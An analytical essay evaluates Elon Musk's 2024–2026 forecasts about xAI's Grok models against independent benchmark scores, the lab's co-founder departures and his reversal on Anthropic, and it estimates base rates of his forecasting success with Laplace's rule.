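Eleven people founded xAI with Musk. Three of them left in 2024 and 2025, including Igor Babuschkin, who had defended the Grok 3 charts. The other eight left in the first three months of 2026, going by Tech.az's order of departures. The last two were Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training, and Ross Nordeen, who reportedly left on Friday 27 March (The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026)). Some later articles say that all eleven had gone "by May", which is true but makes the departures look slower than they were.

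The departures immediately set back xAI's most ambitious product, "Macrohard", an AI agent meant to do any office job. The company reportedly paused it when its leader, Toby Pohlen, left a few weeks after his appointment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain*). Yet that same month Tesla and xAI announced a joint version called Digital Optimus, which Musk expected people to be using in about six months, around September. In November SpaceX moved engineers from Digital Optimus to work on Grok's core features.

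Musk played down the exits, telling staff in February that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. xAI also hired two employees from the coding company Cursor. Musk publicly apologised to the "many talented people" xAI had turned down over the years and said he was going back through the rejected applications.

All this probably counts less against the forecast than it seemed to at the time. In June Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called xAI "a complete train wreck" on its "third restart". He invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX 'isn't an AI company'*), so he wasn't a neutral judge. Two weeks later the company released Grok 4.5, which Artificial Analysis ranked as the best model from anyone but Anthropic. A lab can evidently lose all but one of its founders and still improve quickly, perhaps because it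 keeps their work and its computers.

Musk had given xAI nine and a half months to catch up, and by his own account it had to spend part of that time rebuilding its foundations. On 17 April, the day the Grok 4.3 beta came out, he wrote that xAI had "a lot of catching up to do" (Basenor's *Elon Musk*). The remark is compatible with catching up by December, but it doesn't suggest that the first month had gone especially well.

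### The request to wait three years

In an exchange with Peter Diamandis on 26 May, Musk gave a later date, asking critics to look again in three years, which would be May 2029. He didn't say what they would see, so this is hardly a forecast, though he plainly expected them to be impressed.

He defended the request by citing SpaceX's history. In a second reply, he wrote that the company "had achieved nothing of note after 3 years" and that people had written it off as dead after six years and three failed launches in a row (IBTimes UK). The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing a young company, but it is weak support for his dates. xAI turns six in July 2029, so if it followed SpaceX's path, it would be at its lowest point in the same year that the March forecast put it far ahead of everyone else.

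Diamandis, a SpaceX investor, had already defended Musk's record. "His time frames may be off, but he'll eventually get there," he said in a New York Times article that the Fort Worth Star-Telegram carried in April. This is a good defence for rockets, because a reusable rocket that arrives five years late still works, and nobody else had one in the meantime. In AI, competitors keep improving, so a Grok that reached the leading models' March 2026 level in 2028 would be two years behind.

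### "Clearly wrong about Anthropic"

Musk made his worst forecast about a rival on 23 September 2025, when he wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". A year and a day later, he forecast that SpaceX could take first place.

On 9 July 2026 he took it back. A user had told him that he could "kill" Anthropic by cutting off the computers it rented from SpaceX. Musk replied that he would never cut them off in a way that hurt Anthropic badly, that he had been "clearly wrong about Anthropic", and that it was "obviously currently the leader in AI". The Washington Examiner published its article about the post on the afternoon of 9 July, so the 10 July date given by some outlets, including the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* (2026), can't be right. The ID numbers in the links to the two posts in *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026) confirm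 both dates.

The original claim was extreme. An outcome outside the set of possible outcomes has a probability of zero, and a zero can't be corrected by evidence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Anthropic wins (W) after some new evidence (E) is

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / P(E)

If P(W) is zero, the right-hand side is also zero, however good Anthropic's next model is. Musk did change his mind, so he can't have literally meant zero, and may have meant something like 1 or 2%. In September 2025 it was reasonable to think that Anthropic was behind, since GPT-5 was first on Epoch AI's index. But first place in AI changes every few months, so it was unreasonable to be nearly certain that Anthropic would stay behind.

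Strictly, the forecast hasn't failed, because leading in July 2026 didn't mean Anthropic had won, and nobody has defined what winning would be. Musk could have defended himself on those grounds. To his credit, he instead treated Anthropic's lead as enough to show that he had been wrong, which also shows how he judges such forecasts.

Between the two posts he attacked Anthropic repeatedly. In January he joked that its fate was to be "misanthropic". In February, when it raised $30 billion, he called its models "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of stealing training data on a massive scale. In March he asked whether there was a more hypocritical company. These were complaints about Anthropic's character and made no prediction about its models, so he could have made them and still expected it to win. The Miami Herald groups them with the September post as one long run of hostility.

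His tone changed on 6 May, the day SpaceX announced that it would rent computers to Anthropic. Musk wrote that he had met senior people there and that "No one set off my evil detector". Few observers attributed the change to the meetings alone. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports analysts' view that the deal had little to do with Anthropic itself and a lot to do with SpaceX's coming prospectus. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) quotes a market researcher who said "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner", pointing to the two companies' shared dislike of Sam Altman.

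So by July Musk had a commercial reason to be polite about Anthropic. He also had a reason not to be, because SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5 one day earlier and praising a competitor was poor advertising for it. His judgment agreed with the independent ranking by Artificial Analysis, which had three Anthropic models at the top and Grok 4.5 behind them. The reversal looks like an honest reading of the scores, even if commercial interests made it easier to say.

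Musk didn't explain what had misled him. He may have relied too much on computing power, which he has always considered very important. FutureSearch compared five leading labs and ranked Google first for computing power, xAI second and Anthropic last. It also found that Anthropic led on model quality despite having by far the least access to data. Someone who ranked the labs by their chips and data would have picked Google to win in the West and written off Anthropic, as Musk did. This is a guess about his reasoning, but if it's right, it is also a reason for caution about his September 2026 forecast, which again relies mainly on computing power.

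### Why a mistake about a rival matters

Many of Musk's earlier missed forecasts, such as the release dates of Grok 3.5 and Grok 5, concerned only his own company. When he predicts that Grok will overtake a competitor's model, he is also predicting how good that model will be by then, so the forecast can be wrong even if he is exactly right about Grok.

The pace that xAI needed in March shows how this works. If the leaders kept to their usual speed, xAI had to go 1.7 times as fast. Suppose instead that they sped up by half. Over 9.6 months they would then cover the equivalent of 14.4 months at the old speed, and xAI would need

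(14.4 + 7) / 9.6 ≈ 2.2

times the old speed to draw level. Everything about xAI could go to plan, with a pace that would have been enough in March, and it would still finish the year almost five months behind as measured at the old speed.

Musk also can't watch his rivals' models in training the way he can watch Grok. Even with that advantage, his dates for Grok have often been wrong, and there is no reason to expect his forecasts of rivals' models to be better.

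First place is harder still, because SpaceX has to pass every rival. If it had a 70% chance of passing each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by a given date, and the three results were independent, its chance of passing all three would be 0.7³, or 34%. The results aren't independent, since an excellent Grok would probably beat all three, so the real figure would be between 34% and 70%. A forecaster also has to identify the strongest rival. In March Musk was focused on Google, but four months later Anthropic's models dominated the top of Arena's text leaderboard.

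A forecast can also come true because a rival suffers a setback. On 11 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic took both off the market. Fable returned on 1 July, a week before Grok 4.5 came out. If the order had lasted until the autumn, Grok would have faced weaker competition from released models without improving at all. Nobody at SpaceX could have forecast the order in March, and the company would have deserved little credit for its effect on Grok's standing.

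### What is still open

Musk's March forecast that xAI would "catch up this year" has a deadline of 31 December 2026, 25 days after 6 December. He was replying to a post that put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ahead, so xAI has to catch up with all three. To do that, it needs only a model about as good as their best released ones, because Musk didn't claim that it would pass them in 2026.

SpaceXAI did get closer. In August, Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and just below Claude Fable 5, according to Axios. On a generous reading, the forecast had nearly come true with four months left.

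Musk himself didn't think it was done. That same month he told the staff of Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought, that his AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing (The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*). He also briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred engineers "Sell compute because we can't compete". 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026) takes this from a New York Times report of 23 November, which cited three people familiar with the matter and said Musk had recently told employees the company was behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Remarks to staff are an imperfect measure of a model, since a manager may exaggerate to make people work harder, but these agree with his public concession on 10 November that Grok 4.8 couldn't beat Claude Opus 5.5.

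The forecast can still come true if SpaceXAI releases a much better model before the new year. That looks unlikely, perhaps a 5% chance, because Grok 5 is now expected in January or February.

In March Musk said that xAI would catch up with the leaders by the end of the year, wherever they were by then. The parity part of his September forecast has a deadline one week earlier but an easier target. He was cautiously optimistic about matching Fable or GPT-6, most likely as they stood that month, so SpaceX could do that and still be behind the leaders at the end of the year.

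On a strict reading, the 2029 forecast stays open until 31 December 2029, and anything less than a large and obvious lead would count as a miss.

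## Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and the claim to be first in August 2026

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. Between early July and mid-August, the company narrowed its gap with the leader on the Intelligence Index from 22 points to two. This period supports Musk's September forecast better than any other in Grok's history, partly because an outside firm did the measuring.

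Grok 4.3 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Index on 30 April, four points more than the latest Grok 4.20, according to Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026). On 16 June Artificial Analysis switched to version 4.1 of the Index, which it described as a shift towards agentic work, with harder tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Grok 4.3 scored only 38 on the new version. Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July, a gain of 16 points, though comparing that with Grok 4.3's April score would make the gain look like one point.

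### Grok 4.5

Musk was unusually restrained about Grok 4.5. Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*, quotes him calling it "an Opus-class model", but faster and cheaper. In a follow-up, Musk wrote that in internal tests it was "roughly comparable" with Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which was not the newest Opus. The company went a little further with a launch chart that showed Grok 4.5 ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

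The independent results mostly support Musk's claim. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) ranks Grok 4.5 behind Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (56). Because GPT-5.5 was ahead, Grok 4.5 wasn't quite the best model from outside Anthropic.

It also came fourth on GDPval-AA, a test of professional office work, with a rating of 1543 compared with 1600 for Opus 4.8. It had the top score on customer service for a simulated bank, though only 33%.

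Grok 4.5 did best at coding. It scored 76 on the firm's Coding Agent Index, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. Each model ran inside its maker's own coding tool, so the scores reflect the model and the tool together. Grok cost about $2.49 a task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5.

SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens (pieces of text) and $6 per million output tokens, more than 60% below the prices of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The model also produced less text, and an average task on the Intelligence Index cost $0.31.

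One result was worse than before. On the firm's factual questions, Grok 4.5 got 52% right and Grok 4.3 had got 35%. But its "hallucination rate", the share of the remaining questions on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, rose from 25% to 54%. The score for this test is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong:

52 − 0.54 × 48 ≈ 26

Grok 4.3 scored 18, so the new model did better overall, but it gave wrong answers to about a quarter of all the questions.

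Grok 4.5 dropped from fourth to about seventh in eight days as rivals released higher-scoring models. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 and the smaller Terra at 55, both released within two days of Grok 4.5, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 57.

By 12 August its score had risen from 54 to 56, probably because of a rescoring on 6 August, when Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that grade some of the tests and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest gain was 2.7. The published scores are rounded, so the actual rise could be as small as one point. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also rose by two points between July and August, so Grok remained just as far behind them.

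### The larger base model and Cursor

Musk said Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, three times as many as its predecessor, Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI trained the new model on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, with a lot of material from coding, science, engineering and maths. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that it was the first Grok the company trained with Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool.

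SpaceX exercised its option to buy Cursor for $60 billion shortly after listing on the stock market. According to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5*, the deal was expected to close in the third quarter, so the two companies trained a model together before the purchase was complete.

A coding tool can give an AI lab records of real work, such as what programmers asked for, which suggestions they kept and which they deleted. xAI had failed to build a competitive coding tool and presumably had few such records. The strong coding results fit the idea that Cursor helped a lot. But the model also had much more factual knowledge than Grok 4.3, which is unlikely to have come from a coding tool and might have come from the threefold increase in size. SpaceXAI changed the size and the training material together, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 16 points came from each.

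### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 came five weeks later and built on Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer supplementary training run that used good engineering data and model-generated material on reasoning. SpaceXAI then had Grok 4.5 write worked examples for the next stage of training and used model-based checks to remove the bad ones. Finally, it trained Grok 4.6 with reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from office work to computer-aided design.

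Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the model a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Claude Opus 5 (63) and Claude Fable 5 (62). The score had risen five points in 35 days. On the same version of the Index, SpaceXAI had gained 18 points in the 69 days from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, nearly twice the rate. Points may be harder to gain near the top of the scale, so this doesn't prove that progress was slowing, but it doesn't suggest that progress was accelerating either.

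SpaceXAI correctly claimed that Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Index. It compared Grok's results on ten tests with those of Sol and Fable 5, but left out Opus 5, the model in first place. Grok 4.6 beat Fable 5 on three of the ten (two tests of office work and one of legal work) and lost on seven, mostly by narrow margins. On Cursor's coding benchmark, Grok scored 69.9% and Fable 5 scored 70.5%. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which tests command-line work, where Grok scored 26% and Fable 5 scored 34.1%.

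Grok 4.6's best results were again on agentic work. On GDPval-AA, only Opus 5 was clearly ahead of it, and Fable 5's score was too close to its own to rank the two. On AA-Briefcase, the simulated business project with thousands of files, Artificial Analysis called Grok 4.6 "Fable 5-tier", with 1577 points to Fable 5's 1574. Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Opus 5.

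Token prices stayed at $2 and $6, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5 and $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the average cost per task rose from $0.31 to $0.84. That was still low for a model this good, but customers who looked only at the price list would have missed the increase.

### "Objectively #1"

In August Musk called Grok 4.6 "objectively #1" on intelligence, speed and cost. If he meant it was first on each of the three, he was wrong on all of them.

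Two models scored higher than Grok 4.6 on the Index, which measures intelligence. Grok 4.6 also wasn't first on GDPval-AA or AA-Briefcase, and it scored 50.7% on the banking test, just behind Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%.

The evidence on speed is weaker because the best figures date from after August. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* puts the model at 13.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.7 for models in its price range. The tasks are harder than those in the August Index, and some of the competitors are newer, so Grok 4.6 may have compared better at its launch. It also finished long jobs in fewer turns than Opus 5. But being first is a strong claim, and in July the fastest model on the market was Mercury 2, from a different company.

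On cost, Kimi K3 was exactly as cheap per task, at $0.84, and Grok 4.5 was less than half the price.

Musk may have meant the combination of intelligence and cost, and his case for that was much stronger. On a chart of intelligence against cost per task, Grok 4.6 was on the Pareto frontier with a score of 61, which means that no other model scored at least as high for less money. The firm was referring to this when it wrote that SpaceXAI led on cost efficiency.

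Still, many models can be on such a frontier at once. The model with the top score is always on it, whatever its price, so Opus 5 was too. Whether Opus 5 or Grok 4.6 is the better buy depends on how much two extra points are worth to the customer. A bank checking contracts and a student checking homework could reasonably disagree about that, and no measurement will settle it, so "objectively" is the least defensible word in the claim.

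This advantage had also gone by 7 September, when Artificial Analysis listed the labs with models on the frontier and SpaceXAI was no longer among them. OpenAI held most of the frontier with a new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Index had become harder in the meantime, so Grok may have lost its place partly because of the new tests and partly because of the new competitor.

### Grok 4.7

In mid-August, Musk said that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and, after more training on a huge amount of SpaceX data, would "exceed all current models", Axios reported. In early September he said it would be released in ten days, around 12 September. According to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*, he expected it to have 2.1 trillion parameters, perform better than Grok 4.6 in every aspect and use tokens more efficiently.

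The model came out on 21 September, nine days after the date Musk had given. That date was only ten days away when he gave it. The delay was small but resembled the one with Grok 3.5, when Musk also missed a date that was days away.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) credits a new, larger base model and a longer run of reinforcement learning on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. It doesn't mention the SpaceX data. The company called the model "highly competitive in its class", a far smaller claim than Musk's, and published these results:

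| Test | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AA-Briefcase 1.1 (office work) | 1,546 | 1,657 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 53.0% | 64.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
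| Harvey (legal work) | 15.8% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 48.5% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 on all seven tests and beat Fable 5.1, then Anthropic's newest Fable, on three. The CursorBench result deserves some caution because SpaceX owns Cursor, which makes the test, though Fable 5.1 came first on it.

GPT-6 Astra appears only in the announcement's charts. Grok 4.7 scored higher than Astra on GDPval, 1695 to 1542, but lower on EEBench (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*).

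Grok 4.7's independent score is lower than these results might suggest. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI* scores Grok 4.7 at 35 and Grok 4.6 at 31 on version 5.0.1 of the Index, which is much harder than the August version. At its highest effort setting, Grok 4.7 cost $7.77 and took 24.5 minutes per task, while Grok 4.6 cost $4.68 and took 13 minutes. Musk had promised better token efficiency, but Grok 4.7 writes far more per task, according to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026).

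The same figures can be read more favourably. At its low setting, Grok 4.7 also scored 31, for $2.92 and in under ten minutes, so customers who were happy with Grok 4.6 could get the same quality for almost 40% less. Grok 4.7 also guessed less. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 29%, with 47% of the factual questions answered correctly. That means it gave wrong answers to about 15% of all questions, down from 26% for Grok 4.5.

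Grok 4.7 didn't exceed all the models that were current in August, so the forecast counts as not met. Opus 5 scored 49% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Artificial Analysis' own run, 11 points above the figure SpaceXAI published for Grok 4.7. Musk placed Grok 4.7 only about level with Opus 5.

### From Fable 5 in August to Fable in September

In August, Grok 4.6 was one point behind Fable 5 on the Index. Six weeks later, with a better Grok on sale, Musk thought the level of Fable or GPT-6 was still two to three months away. SpaceXAI had never claimed to match Fable 5 in general, so this was not a retreat, though it can look like one. Artificial Analysis had used the phrase "Fable 5-tier" to describe Grok's result on a single test.

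Newer rivals explain part of the difference. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were not yet in the ranking when Grok 4.6 came out. Less than a month later, on 7 September, both led Artificial Analysis' Index with 53 points. On the same version of the index, Anthropic's previous best Fable model, Fable 5, had 50 points and OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 47.

The August tests had also made Grok 4.6 look closer to the leaders than it was. It scored about 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, in line with the best models, but that version was too easy to show the gap between them. On the much harder version 4.0, Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at 17.2%, while Opus 5 got 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 39.9%. Those two models were already its competitors in August, so new releases can't account for the gap.

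This wasn't true of every new test. On AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work across business software and joined the Index in September, Grok 4.6 scored 66.7%, just behind GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. Grok was weak mainly on long, difficult technical tasks, which SpaceXAI emphasised when it trained Grok 4.7.

The gap to first place on the Index shows both effects together:

| Date | Index version | Best Grok | Best model overall | Gap |
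|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 4.1 | Grok 4.3: 38 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 22 |
| 8 July | 4.1 | Grok 4.5: 54 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 6 |
| 12 August | 4.1.1 | Grok 4.6: 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |
| Late October | 5 | Grok 4.7: 35 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 23 |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. Version 5 spreads scores out more, and Opus 5.5 is newer than Musk's forecast, so the row doesn't show that SpaceXAI lost everything it had gained since June. But a difference in scale can't change the order of the models, and in early November Artificial Analysis scored two low-priced models, Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36, one point above the best Grok. SpaceXAI was probably further behind in September than it appeared from the August scores.

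## What the earlier forecasts show together

Between March 2024 and September 2026, Musk made at least 15 forecasts about Grok that have since come due. The table shows a strict and a lenient verdict for each. Under the strict rule, the whole claim had to be true by the due date. Under the lenient rule, a forecast gets three extra months, success on a single general measure is enough, and ambiguous wording is read in Musk's favour. For example, Grok 4 counts as the promised Grok 3.5 under another name.

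| Made | Claim | Due | Measure | Strict | Lenient | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2024 | Grok 2 beats current AI "on all metrics" | 31 May 2024 | xAI's eight tests, LMArena | No | Yes | 2.4 |
| July 2024 | Grok 2 out in August | 31 August 2024 | Release | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 22 July 2024 | Grok 3 most powerful "by every metric" | 31 December 2024 | General measures | No | Yes | 1.6 |
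| 13 February 2025 | Grok 3 out in a matter of weeks | Mid-March 2025 | Release | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 29 April 2025 | Grok 3.5 out "next week" | 11 May 2025 | Release | No | Yes | 1.9 |
| 12 May 2025 | Grok 3.5 needs "another week or so" | About 19 May 2025 | Release | No | Yes | 1.7 |
| Late June 2025 | Grok 4 out shortly after 4 July | July 2025 | Release | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok likely to discover new technologies | 31 December 2025 | Documented invention | No | No | – |
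| August 2025 | Grok 5 out and "crushingly good" | 31 December 2025 | Release, general measures | No | No | 11+ |
| 14 November 2025 | Grok 5 out and best on every metric | 31 March 2026 | Release, general measures | No | No | 8+ |
| 25 November 2025 | Grok "should hit rank 1" | 31 January 2026 | LMArena | No | No | 5+ |
| 25 May 2026 | Grok 4.5 out in two to three weeks | 15 June 2026 | Release | No | Yes | 0.8 |
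| July 2026 | Grok 4.6 out around 7 August | 7 August 2026 | Release | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.7 to "exceed all current models" | Mid-September 2026 | General measures | No | No | – |
| Early September 2026 | Grok 4.7 out in ten days | About 12 September 2026 | Release | No | Yes | 0.3 |

A plus sign marks a delay that was still ongoing at the last check, and a dash means the claim has no known date of success.

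Musk's March 2024 post on Grok 2 gave no date, but The Decoder reported soon afterwards that he expected the model to surpass GPT-4 by May. Basenor's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026) describes the post that gave the deadline for Grok 4.5, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters then called V9-Medium. The deadline for Grok 4.6 comes from Mullick's *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away* (2026).

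The table leaves out forecasts that are still open, such as Musk's promise to catch up with the leaders in 2026. It also leaves out undated forecasts and claims about the present, such as "objectively #1". His 2024 forecast about the Colossus cluster, which roughly came true, is missing too, because it concerned hardware.

### Late models and weaker models

Musk met three of the 15 forecasts under the strict rule and ten under the lenient one.

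Eight of the forecasts were only about when a model would come out. SpaceXAI or its predecessor met three of these dates and missed the other five by 5 to 59 days. The median delay across all eight was 7 days.

In the other seven, Musk also predicted how good Grok would be, and none of those predictions came true on time. Two, both from 2024, came true later, at least on some reading. A common defence of Musk is that he gets the dates wrong but the substance right. That fits his first forecasts about Grok but, so far, none of the five he has made about its quality since July 2025. Two of those five could still come true very late with Grok 5.

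How far ahead Musk was forecasting may matter as much. He missed all six forecasts that he made nine weeks or more before they were due. The three he met were due in less than eight weeks. All six long-range forecasts were also claims about quality, so it's hard to tell whether the lead time or the kind of claim explains the misses. Both parts of the September forecast were due more than nine weeks after he made it.

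Musk forecast that Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 5 would each succeed on every metric. None of these forecasts has held, although Grok 2 and Grok 3 did succeed on some metrics. His narrower forecast, "rank 1 by Jan", also failed, even though it required the top rank on only one leaderboard.

xAI's first places on the general measures lasted from a day to about four weeks. Most labs' leads are short, though. Aigazine reports an analysis by LMArena itself, in which the average top model kept first place for about 35 days, left the top five within five months and left the top ten after about seven. Grok 4.1 was already twentieth after less than five months, so it fell unusually fast.

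Underestimating rivals explains only some of Musk's missed forecasts. It fits Grok 2, which beat the models of March 2024 but faced newer ones in August, and it fits what he wrote about Anthropic. With Grok 4.7, he instead overrated his own model. He had said it would exceed models already on sale, so nothing his rivals did afterwards could have made the forecast wrong.

### A base rate from the record

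The closest precedents for the first-place part of the forecast are Musk's five forecasts that a Grok model would be better than every other model. They are the forecasts about Grok 2, Grok 3 and Grok 4.7, the November 2025 one about Grok 5, and "rank 1 by Jan". Under the strict rule, none of the five counts as correct.

The raw success rate is therefore 0%, but five misses don't make a sixth certain. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to get a usable probability from so few cases:

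(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

For none out of five, that is 1/7, or about 14%. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every success rate p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A forecaster with success rate p misses five times in a row with probability (1 − p)⁵, so high rates lose most of their weight after five misses. The average of the rates, weighted in this way, is

∫ p(1 − p)⁵ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁵ dp = (1/42) / (1/6) = 1/7

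with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

The choice of rule and of comparison class moves the answer a long way:

| Forecasts counted | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Grok better than every other model | 0 of 5, so 14% | 2 of 5, so 43% |
| Any claim about quality | 0 of 7, so 11% | 2 of 7, so 33% |
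| Release date only | 3 of 8, so 40% | 8 of 8, so 90% |
| All | 3 of 15, so 24% | 10 of 15, so 65% |

The top row applies to first place. Its lenient figure of 43% allows three months' grace, so it counts Grok 2 and Grok 3, which were 2.4 and 1.6 months late. Musk's "about six months" allows perhaps one extra month. With one month's grace, neither would count, and the lenient figure would also be 14%.

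The record provides much less evidence on the parity part, which has a fixed target, because only two of the closed forecasts also measured Grok against models that already existed. Grok 2 passed its target late, and Grok 4.7 didn't pass. Laplace's rule gives 1/4 under the strict rule and 2/4 under the lenient one, but with only two cases, these estimates depend heavily on the imaginary success and failure that Laplace's rule adds.

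### Why the base rate is weak

Five cases are too few to estimate Musk's true success rate precisely. Under Laplace's assumptions, there is about a 5% chance that it is above 39%.

The starting assumption is also questionable, since a 50% chance before any evidence is generous for a claim to be the best in the world. If four labs compete for first place, a neutral starting point would be nearer 25%. With the same weight of two imaginary cases, that halves the result to (0 + 0.5) / (5 + 2), or 7%.

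Some of these misses share a cause. The delay to Grok 5 caused two missed release dates and probably the missed "rank 1 by Jan" forecast, because xAI had no new model to raise its ranking. The two missed dates for Grok 3.5 also came from a single delay. If each model counts once, none of the four forecasts of beating every rival came true, and the rule gives 17%. This hardly changes the estimate, but it leaves even less evidence behind it.

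Selection bias is a bigger worry. Journalists write about a missed deadline and bring it up again at the next one, but hardly anyone writes that a model came out on the day Musk said it would. Suppose he made 12 forecasts and half came true. If a researcher finds all six failures but only two of the six successes, his success rate will appear to be 25% instead of 50%. Greenberg and M. raise this objection to their own count in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* and can't rule it out.

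Selection can also work in the other direction, by leaving failures out of the record. A vague promise that nobody follows up is never recorded as a failure, and the table omits one reported target for Grok 5, the second quarter of 2026, because no quotation supports it. The release forecasts are the most vulnerable to selection. It is probably a small problem for the forecasts of first place, because xAI would have advertised a clear first place.

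### How often each lab has led

A second base rate ignores what Musk wrote and asks how often his company has been in front. Epoch AI publishes its capability scores with release dates, from which one can work out the leader on most days. The counts below run from 1 January 2024 to 16 June 2026, a total of 897 days:

| Lab | Days in first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 656 | 73% |
| Anthropic | 84 | 9% |
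| Google | 45 | 5% |
| xAI | 0 | 0% |
| Uncertain | 112 | 12% |

The uncertain days fall between 29 February and 20 June 2024. Claude 3 Opus led at the start of that period but can't have led throughout, because no lead after GPT-4's lasted more than 98 days. xAI's model at the time was far too weak to have led.

xAI's share of zero slightly understates how close it came to leading. Grok 4 was less than half a point behind o3-pro in July 2025, and with a marginally higher score it would have led for 29 days, or 3% of the total. Some of OpenAI's leads were also narrow. In February 2026, its GPT-5.3 Codex was only 0.3 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. A different measure would also give different shares. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), which is based on revenue and attention as well as benchmarks, describes Google taking the lead from OpenAI in late 2025 and Anthropic leading by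 spring 2026. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI was first for that whole spring.

These shares suit the strict question of who will be first on 24 March 2027. Musk's own wording needs only one day in front. Since GPT-4 lost the lead, 17 models have taken it in about 120 weeks, or one every seven weeks. That makes about 3.7 openings in six months. xAI took none of the 17, so Laplace's rule gives it 1/19 for each opening, and its chance of taking at least one is

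1 − (18/19)^3.7 ≈ 18%

This is close to the 14% from Musk's own record. The agreement is partly luck, and the two figures aren't independent, since both reflect how rarely Grok has been first.

The calculation also assumes that any lab could have taken the lead at each change. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but at least seven of those times one OpenAI model replaced another. The leading lab needs a smaller improvement than its rivals to produce the next top model, so 18% is probably a little high for xAI up to June. The data end before Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, which is a reason to raise the estimate.

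### Self-driving cars and Mars

Musk has made far more forecasts about cars and rockets than about Grok, and several people have counted them. The largest count is in the New York Times article *Elon Musk Has Delivered on Few of His Hundreds of Public Business Goals*, by Grind, Ewing and colleagues. They found 602 dated business goals, including xAI's, in his public statements over 15 years. Musk met 19% on time and was late or failed on 35%. Another 33% were impossible to verify, and 13% weren't yet due (NDTV).

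Most headlines used the 19% figure, which understates his record because it includes goals without a known result. Among goals with a known result, he met 35%. His success rate has fallen, from nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 to fewer than half of those from 2020. The number he achieves each year has barely changed recently, while the number he announces has grown (FlowingData, 2026).

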